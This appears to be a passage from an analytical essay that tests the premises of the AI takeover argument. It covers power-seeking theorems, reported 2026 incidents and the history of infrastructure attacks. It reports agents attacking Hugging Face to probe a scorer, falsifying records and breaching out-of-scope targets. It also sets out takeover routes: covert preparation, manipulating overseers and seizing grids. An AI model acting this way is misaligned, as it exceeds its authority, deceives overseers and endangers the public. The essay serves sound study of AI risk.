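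The main theorems are about which actions are optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If any 100 different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in 1% of the assignments. In the other 99%, an optimal policy avoids shutdown.

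Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to more complicated environments where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result about power to nearly optimal policies.

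None of this shows that trained AI systems seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Developers also don't choose rewards at random. The reward they choose may not become the system's aim, because training uses reward to adjust behaviour and can produce different aims or no stable aims.

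"Power" in the theorems means the ability to achieve many different goals, which needn't come at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand whether such policies tend to disempower others.

### Wanting some power and wanting to rule

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the gap between power being useful to an AI and the AI trying to seize it is much larger than it looks. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the takeover argument to work, many AIs must seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful or that many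 AIs would seek some of it. Avoiding shutdown would make such an AI harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the AI would be dangerous to begin with.

Thorstad also thinks the counting argument proves too much. Suppose developers replaced the single shutdown state with an enormous network of states that the AI could never leave, and in each of them it did something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network were large enough, most reward functions would favour entering it, so the argument seems to imply that developers could make an AI safe by adding enough harmless states.

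The obvious reply is that a sophisticated AI would see all these states as much the same, and that an AI with aims in the outside world would have no use for any of them. This seems right, but as Thorstad points out, it abandons the counting argument. The AI's aims are then what matter, and we can learn little about them from the number of states on each side.

He makes a similar point about people. Somebody who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of shuffling the values they place on these options would make them a criminal. It doesn't follow that they came close to becoming one. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend expecting power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function only when there is no other information. Developers do have other information, though they may still find it hard to specify a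 reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but doubts that this favours disempowering people, since that could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The bias against chance doesn't clearly favour a takeover either, because although people are unpredictable, trying to overthrow them would also leave a great deal to chance.

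Other philosophers have questioned individual steps. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any of its goals. A defender could reply that before the change, the agent still has the goal and can foresee its loss and act to prevent it.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters because almost anything might slightly help someone achieve a goal. For example, owning a navy might make someone marginally more likely to finish a crossword, but that would be a poor reason to want a navy.

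### Machines that know what people mean

Loosemore objects that these scenarios describe an AI intelligent enough to overpower everyone but unable to recognize that nobody wants what it is doing. One standard example is an AI that tries to make people happy by forcing them all onto a dopamine drip. He traces the problem to an assumption that AI will follow a literal goal through rigid logic, and argues that developers could easily make a system check with its programmers before acting.

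Thorstad makes a newer version of this objection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim, and it suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

Defenders of the takeover argument usually reply that understanding what people want is different from being motivated by it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it could predict people would object to the tumours, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if a rule got in the way several days into a task.

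Eric Drexler proposed a different way to avoid the problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A service that designs chips could be far better at it than any person and still have no reason to seize a power grid. Drexler thought AI research could work this way too, in which case the self-improvement loop wouldn't need an agent with lasting aims of its own.

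This shows that a system can be capable without having long-term aims, but customers may want both. They will often pay more for a system that can finish a long project without supervision. It's also harder to limit the means an agent uses than to limit its task.

### When seizing control would pay

Even an AI with aims of its own would have to prefer seizing control to cooperating. Suppose cooperation gives it one unit of whatever it wants each month. An attempt to seize control gives it nothing for T months, after which it gets k units a month forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If each month counts γ times as much as the one before, the attempt is worthwhile only if

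p × k × γᵀ > 1

For an attempt that lasts three years and has a 10% chance of success, control has to be worth more than 14 times as much as cooperation if γ is 0.99, and more than 440 times as much if γ is 0.9.

The popular version of the takeover argument needs three assumptions here and states none of them.

- The AI has large-scale aims, so that control is worth vastly more to it than cooperation. If control could only double what it gets, the three-year attempt would need a 72% chance of success, even with γ at 0.99.
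- It has a long planning horizon, which means that γ is close to 1.
- It judges that seizure would beat cooperation, taking into account the chance of failure and what people would otherwise give it.

Defenders of the argument sometimes reply that even an AI with a modest aim would want more resources to make sure it had achieved it. But increasing certainty from 99% to 99.9% makes control worth only about 1% more than cooperation. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an attempt that took three years wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were guaranteed.

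A stronger reply is that cooperation might not last. Suppose the AI expects its developers to replace it after a year, and a successful takeover would prevent that. If control would double what it gets each month, about an 8% chance of success is now enough to make an attempt worthwhile. This matters only if replacement would frustrate the AI's aims. An AI that wanted a disease cured might accept a better model taking over the work.

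### Unauthorised action in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides unusually detailed evidence of how real AI systems behave. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a message board took part. Each agent was assigned to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof, but many of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

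The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without exploiting the flaws. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method and disqualify them, so they spent much of their joint effort trying to fool it. METR found that they apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack while it was growing fastest. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login credentials. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. This is fairly good evidence that AI agents can seek general-purpose access as an instrumental goal.

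Some agents agreed to end their own runs so that the others could learn more about the scorer, even though this probably meant failing their tasks. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, but it also makes it easier to imagine copies of an AI cooperating in a takeover.

The attack also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their authority, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One refused to take part and another limited what it did, but METR found that such doubts very rarely changed the agents' behaviour. Of the 533 agents established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

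About 7% of the records METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. These findings call for some caution because, as Platformer notes, METR couldn't rule out that the AI model it used to analyse the records had misled it, and METR had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

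The Hugging Face attack is one of several such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

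The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of the model completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off for the Astra tests, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not support the idea that more capable systems respect limits better. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

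These cases support part of premise 5. AI agents have repeatedly overstepped their authority, and in the best-documented case they did so to complete an assigned task. None is evidence that an AI aimed to take over.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it predicts overreach for the sake of a task. The goal of Minsky's machine is only to prove a theorem, so it isn't very reassuring that the OpenAI agents were only trying to pass a test. But the attack also fits a less alarming explanation, in which training had taught the agents to get high scores by any available means and they would have stopped once further access no longer helped.

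It would help to know whether agents keep acquiring access after it stops being useful for their task. One agent, a main coordinator on the message board, treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the software used in the tests, and seemed to stop pursuing that route when other agents found no connection. METR cautions that the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may instead have run out of budget.

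The tests lasted only days and had a definite end. Many businesses would like agents that can work for months, and an instruction to make a company as profitable as possible has no natural stopping point. An AI might therefore get large-scale, long-term aims from its customers, even if nothing went wrong in training.

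## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Many versions of the takeover argument treat it as obvious that a sufficiently intelligent system seeking control could take it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, covers this step in half a sentence: superintelligent systems may decide to end human existence, and "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger claim, that a machine which knew exactly what to say to people would gain vast power just by sending emails. Premise 6, that greater ability brings power over people and institutions, needs more support than these claims provide.

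### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom tried to supply that support in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*. A reading-group post called *Superintelligence 8* summarises his list of six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
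- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for paying for everything else.

The AI wouldn't need all six skills at the start, because if it were good at AI research, it might build the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

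Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A machine with a strategizing superpower would by definition plan better than all armies and intelligence agencies combined. His list of superpowers therefore describes abilities that would be enough to win, but doesn't show that any machine would acquire them.

He takes the possibility seriously because of an analogy. He argues that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small expansion in what their minds can do. A machine with a similar advantage over humans might dominate them in the same way.

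### Elephants and mice

Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* and objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth did not bring such a gain. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

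In its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denied that Bostrom's argument requires intelligence and power to rise together in every case, or requires an AI to be all-powerful. Human power over chimpanzees is also limited, but it is decisive. The institute added that the claim Davis criticizes is trivially true if "intelligence" means the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or a particular environment.

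If intelligence is defined this way, as the ability to get things done in the world, premise 6 holds, because more of that ability brings more power. But someone would still have to show that skill at AI research brings intelligence in this wider sense.

Davis and MIRI also disagreed about speed. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine can do the same work if people are willing to wait. MIRI answered that saving time is the danger, because scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI compared them to a person sent a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted, who might well dominate that era.

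MIRI's argument about speed is the stronger one, since in a conflict the other side doesn't wait. But the time traveller is a poor example of what thinking alone can do. The traveller would be no more intelligent than anyone else in the eleventh century, and their power would come from equipment that other people had already invented, tested and built. An AI would have to develop equivalent equipment itself, and MIRI concedes in a note that a discovery might depend on building a huge particle accelerator first. Slow experiments would hold the AI back however fast it thought, as they do in the self-improvement loop.

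Another reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, imagines a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. It suggests the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked to a rival. But it also notes that no government or corporation has ever taken over the world, which may indicate an upper limit on how much an organisation can acquire. Bostrom thought bureaucracy and conflicting interests among staff hold large organisations back, and that an AI could avoid some of this because its parts needn't have different goals. This advantage depends on copies of the AI acting as one, which is doubtful when their tasks conflict.

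### Intelligence and techne

Human power has grown enormously over historical time, though human brains have changed little. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) therefore distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. A surgeon with a modern operating theatre has far more techne than an equally intelligent surgeon had in 1700.

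They also argue that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. Machines would therefore overtake the people with the least techne long before those with the most, so the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They conclude that human organisations could control AI.

This seems to weaken Bostrom's comparison with animals. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader said that a human of 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. They could both be right if a small mental difference let humans accumulate practical knowledge, and that accumulated knowledge then gave them most of their power.

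A machine wouldn't have to repeat that history, because it could learn from what people have written down. If better ways of passing on knowledge made humans powerful, still better ways might make machines more powerful. Copies of an AI could share a useful discovery immediately, whereas people take years to train an apprentice. The range of human techne is wide, but machines could still cross it quickly if they improved fast enough.

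Much of humanity's practical knowledge isn't written down but exists in factories, supply chains and the habits of people who work together. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, calls this kind of collective a superintelligence that has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). An AI trying to seize control would be competing with that collective rather than with any one person, and could use its factories only if it had access to them.

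### Can people limit power separately?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* on access. They say that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects on the world. A system might know how to run a bank but have no permission to move money. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who expect superintelligence tend to treat greater capability as nearly the same as greater power, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can influence how one leads to the other.

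In a later guide to the essay, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They also think people could control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that such control doesn't seem "particularly hard".

One reply is that people may remove the limits themselves. A bank whose AI can make payments saves more work than one whose AI can only draft them, and dkalish mentions the argument that profit and rivalry between the United States and China will overcome obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They may be right about most hospitals and banks, but an AI trying to gain access needs only a few careless organisations.

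Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, objects more broadly in *Import AI 458* that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. His objection holds only if very capable systems can get round limits that hold for weaker ones, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents is some evidence that they can. The agents gained power by finding gaps in particular barriers, so the incident doesn't refute the distinction between capability and power, but it makes the claim that control isn't hard look much too strong.

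### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. Three hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

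Copies of the AI could earn money and rent more computers, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

| Premise | Its place in Karnofsky's argument |
|---|---|
| AI can do AI research as well as people | Kept, because the AI can do any job a person can do remotely |
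| Improvements compound, and chips and human work don't stop the loop | Dropped, though he thinks a loop could multiply the copies |
| One system gets far ahead | Replaced by cooperation among AI systems around the world |
| The system has aims that control would serve | Assumed, and openly set aside for later discussion |
| Greater ability brings power | Changed, so that power comes from numbers and resources |
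| It can reach infrastructure and weapons | Kept, partly because people connect AI to robots and military equipment |
| It can hold what it takes | Kept, through bases that people can't shut down |

This argument improves on those that rely on a single highly intelligent machine, because it doesn't require guessing what a superhuman mind could do. But it assumes that the AIs people use for defence would join in, or at least not intervene.

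The inference from many copies to great resources is also weaker than it looks. Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or trader, but 300 million extra traders would be chasing the same profits, and salaries would fall if that many scientists joined the market at once. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* thought governments would close the stock markets rather than let a single trading AI dominate them. Research is a better route to wealth because an invention can create new value, though somebody still has to manufacture it.

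### Where ability turns into results

Intelligence produces results most directly in mathematics and programming. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on anyone's approval, and a computer can check it in seconds. The same is true of finding a flaw in software, which is why hacking is the most plausible of Bostrom's superpowers.

Forecasting is different because chance limits how well even a perfect mind can do. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given all the information anyone could have. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a lower score is better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, which is the best possible average with that information. A slightly worse forecaster says 60% and scores 0.22 on average.

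Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think such teams are already close to the limit of how accurately these events can be forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with training, data and computers, and that biology doesn't fix what such people can do. Neither side has shown where the limit is. If it is close to what good teams already achieve, a much more intelligent AI would forecast only slightly better.

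More intelligence could help an AI get more information. An AI that could break into its opponents' networks and read their messages would know things that forecasters who don't steal information would not.

In politics and war, opponents also react. Suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and the first wins if their choices match. If the second player decides by tossing a coin, no amount of intelligence lets the first win more than half the time. People are usually much more predictable than a coin, so a clever opponent could often beat them. But people can also change their plans, refuse to negotiate or do something foolish.

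A small advantage can be very valuable if the AI can use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. This helps an AI that makes money through many small trades, but it helps much less with a coup or a war, where the AI may not get a second attempt if the first fails.

### AI against champion debaters

Social manipulation is the superpower that now has the best experimental evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic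 with an AI.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points above the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
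| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. No individual human in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

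This is a problem for Davis, because saving time was enough to beat world champions. But the AI also doesn't much resemble Bostrom's master manipulator. It won by presenting more material than a person could type, and there is no sign that it had found a secret way to manipulate people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

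Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donation result comes close to testing this, since giving costs the donor money. But donors gave at most a pound each, to a cause that most people approve of.

### From winning an argument to commanding an institution

The AI's average effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

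Institutions can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. If an AI had to persuade five officials separately, with a 48% chance each time, it would succeed in about 2.5% of attempts, compared with about 0.5% at the best human rate of 34%. The AI's relative advantage would be large, but about 39 in 40 attempts would fail, and any failure might alert somebody. Real officials would probably be harder to persuade than paid survey participants with nothing at stake.

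A persuaded official may also lack the authority to act, or have to prove who gave the order. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks can keep even a very persuasive AI away from its targets. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on general AI often treat it as a universal solvent for human institutions. The email version of the takeover argument has this fault, because it treats an institution as a collection of individuals who can each be bribed or exploited.

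However, Karnofsky's AIs seek people's cooperation through money, threats and promises to treat their allies well after they win, as well as through persuasion. They could look for the one official whose approval is enough, or concentrate on the people who oversee them. An AI that such a person consulted every day would have far longer than 14 minutes to make its case, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations would last or add up.

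## Taking over power grids, water and other civil infrastructure

An AI that couldn't persuade a power company's engineers to obey it might try to send its own commands directly to their equipment. Premise 7 of the takeover argument is that it could do this, with both infrastructure and weapons, through channels it can reach. For civil infrastructure, part of the premise is already true, because human attackers have caused blackouts over computer networks. But the argument depends on the AI being able to control a grid, which is much harder than causing a blackout.

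### How a water company works

A water company's office network handles email, bills and payroll, and connects to the internet. A separate system, called operational technology, runs the pumps and valves. Sensors measure pressure and chemical levels, and operators in a control room watch the readings and change the settings. Power companies work in much the same way, with circuit breakers in place of valves.

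Ideally, very little would pass between the two networks. But managers want live figures, and suppliers want to service their machines remotely, so companies add connections that an intruder may be able to use.

Safety equipment that works independently of the control room limits what a bad command can do. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a protective relay cuts off a power line that carries too much current. But some safety equipment is itself computerised. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, though this caused the plant to shut down safely.

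Staff can also limit a takeover, because they can often disconnect the control computers and work pumps or breakers by hand. But manual operation is slow and needs enough people who know how to do it.

### Four meanings of "hacking the grid"

An AI that "hacks the grid" in a takeover story could be doing any of four things, which need very different abilities.

| Outcome | What the attacker needs | What usually ends it |
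|---|---|---|
| Entering a network | A stolen password or an unrepaired software flaw | Staff find the intruder and remove it |
| Disrupting a service | Access to something the service depends on, which may only be an office computer | Staff restart the service by hand or from backups |
| Damaging equipment | Detailed knowledge of the machines and a way past their safety equipment | The company repairs or replaces the machines |
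| Directing the system over time | Accurate readings, commands that keep working, fuel, repairs, and staff who can't or won't intervene | Staff disconnect the intruder or stop working |

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a service without compromising its operational technology. In 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The company then shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

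Directing a system is much harder. For example, an AI might want to keep its own data centres supplied while cutting off a city that opposed it. Supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second, so the AI would need to know what the equipment was really doing. It would also depend on people to deliver fuel and replace broken parts, at least until robots could do that work.

An AI that wanted to stay in control couldn't ignore all this the way a saboteur can, because wrecking the grid would also shut down the data centres it ran on once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

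### Stuxnet

The best-known case of damage is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. The security company Symantec found that work on an early version had begun by November 2005, about four years before the damage it is best known for.

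The control system at Iran's enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet software probably arrived on a portable drive. It made centrifuges run at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In a 2013 article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the attack needed resources that few besides states have, and that it only slowed enrichment temporarily.

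Stuxnet secretly sent commands to machines for months, which came closer to directing a system than causing an ordinary blackout does. But it could only break the machines, and only while the operators trusted their screens. Anyone who wants to use a plant openly, or use it as leverage in bargaining, has to give up that secrecy.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. More people than that were affected, since one customer can be a whole household. The US government's industrial control systems response team reported that the hackers hit the three companies within half an hour of one another, probably after extensive reconnaissance. The SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre concluded that the hackers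 had been preparing inside the networks for at least six months.

The attackers used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, and then disabled computers to make recovery harder. The power was out for one to six hours. Staff restored it largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Two months later, the companies were still working with limited computer control.

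Almost a year after that attack, software now known as Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity supply for roughly an hour, until staff again restored power by hand. The software could send commands to the breakers automatically, so nobody had to open them one by one from a hijacked workstation.

The blackout may have been only part of the plan. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays so that staff would damage equipment when they restored power. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, so the attackers probably had state backing, yet they caused only a few hours of disruption.

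There is no publicly documented case of an intruder using a network to control a country's grid or water supply over time. But few attackers have had a reason to try, since criminals want money and a state that wants to hold a power station can send soldiers. The lack of cases is therefore only limited evidence that it would be hard to do.

In March 2022, Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Ukrainian staff kept working there, but by September the plant had stopped producing electricity. The occupiers could keep Ukraine from using the plant much more easily than they could use it themselves.

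### AI in simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an AI tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

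A separate range called Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't finish it. AISI pointed out that this was weak evidence about its skill with operational technology, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first. The May version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

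| Model and month reported | Corporate network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 8 of 10 | Not completed |

The July results come from findings AISI gave Anthropic for the Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. By then, only Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower. On its best attempts, Opus 5 captured three of Cooling Tower's five flags, which are pieces of hidden data that mark progress. On average, it got further than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview.

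Newer models did worse, which is a little surprising, but luck may be part of the explanation. If Opus 5 also had ten attempts and was as capable as Mythos Preview, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview. AISI drew no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology.

Even Mythos Preview's success wouldn't show that an AI could direct a real plant. Each range ends when the attacker reaches a fixed goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. An AI can therefore pass without keeping control afterwards, and nobody tries to retake the plant.

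### What the ranges leave out

Real companies often have security staff who investigate alarms. AISI's ranges record signs of an attack, but nobody acts on them, so an AI can set off alarms without consequences. The networks are small, and AISI builds in weaknesses that make a successful attack possible. It also gives the AI a goal and a way into the network, whereas a real attacker would have to choose a target and find its own way in.

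Choosing a target may not be much of an obstacle. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, much as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

AISI's newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had solved it by July, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview both reached step 21.

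Another test, CyScenarioBench, includes some of the missing defenders. It simulates attacks on networks with monitoring that responds to the intruder and imitation employees, some more careful about security than others. On nine of its challenges, Anthropic found that Opus 5 succeeded in 33.7% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 47%. These rates are much lower than Opus 5's 80% on The Last Ones, but the scenarios differ in other ways too, so the defenders may not be the reason.

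The ranges could also underestimate what AI can do. AISI limits how much text a model may process in each attempt and thinks a higher limit would probably improve the results. Models are also improving quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then did substantially better than that trend.

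OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI had defined this level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra needs the right tools and access to do this.

OpenAI's assessment has some outside support from the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore risky to assume that well-protected utilities are safe because earlier models failed on a hardened range. But finding software flaws mostly helps an intruder enter a network, and the intruder still has to learn how a particular plant works.

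Anthropic was more cautious in its September assessment of its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It wrote that the model was getting closer to fully autonomous cyber operations, but that models at this level still needed human input to complete large operations. The two companies use different thresholds, so their models may be closer in ability than the labels suggest.

### The attack on Monterrey's water company

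An attack in January 2026 gives some idea of what AI can add. An unknown person or group had broken into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data.

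The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to the industrial systems (operational technology, or OT), identified it as an important target, and studied the manufacturer's documentation. Nobody had explicitly told it to look for OT, according to *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security information-sharing body. Claude then tried many likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT.

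The attacker got in but failed to go further. That failure isn't very reassuring, because only a single password protected the server, and the attempt might have succeeded against a weaker one. Even then, the attacker would have needed to understand the pumps and get past any independent safety equipment to do serious damage.

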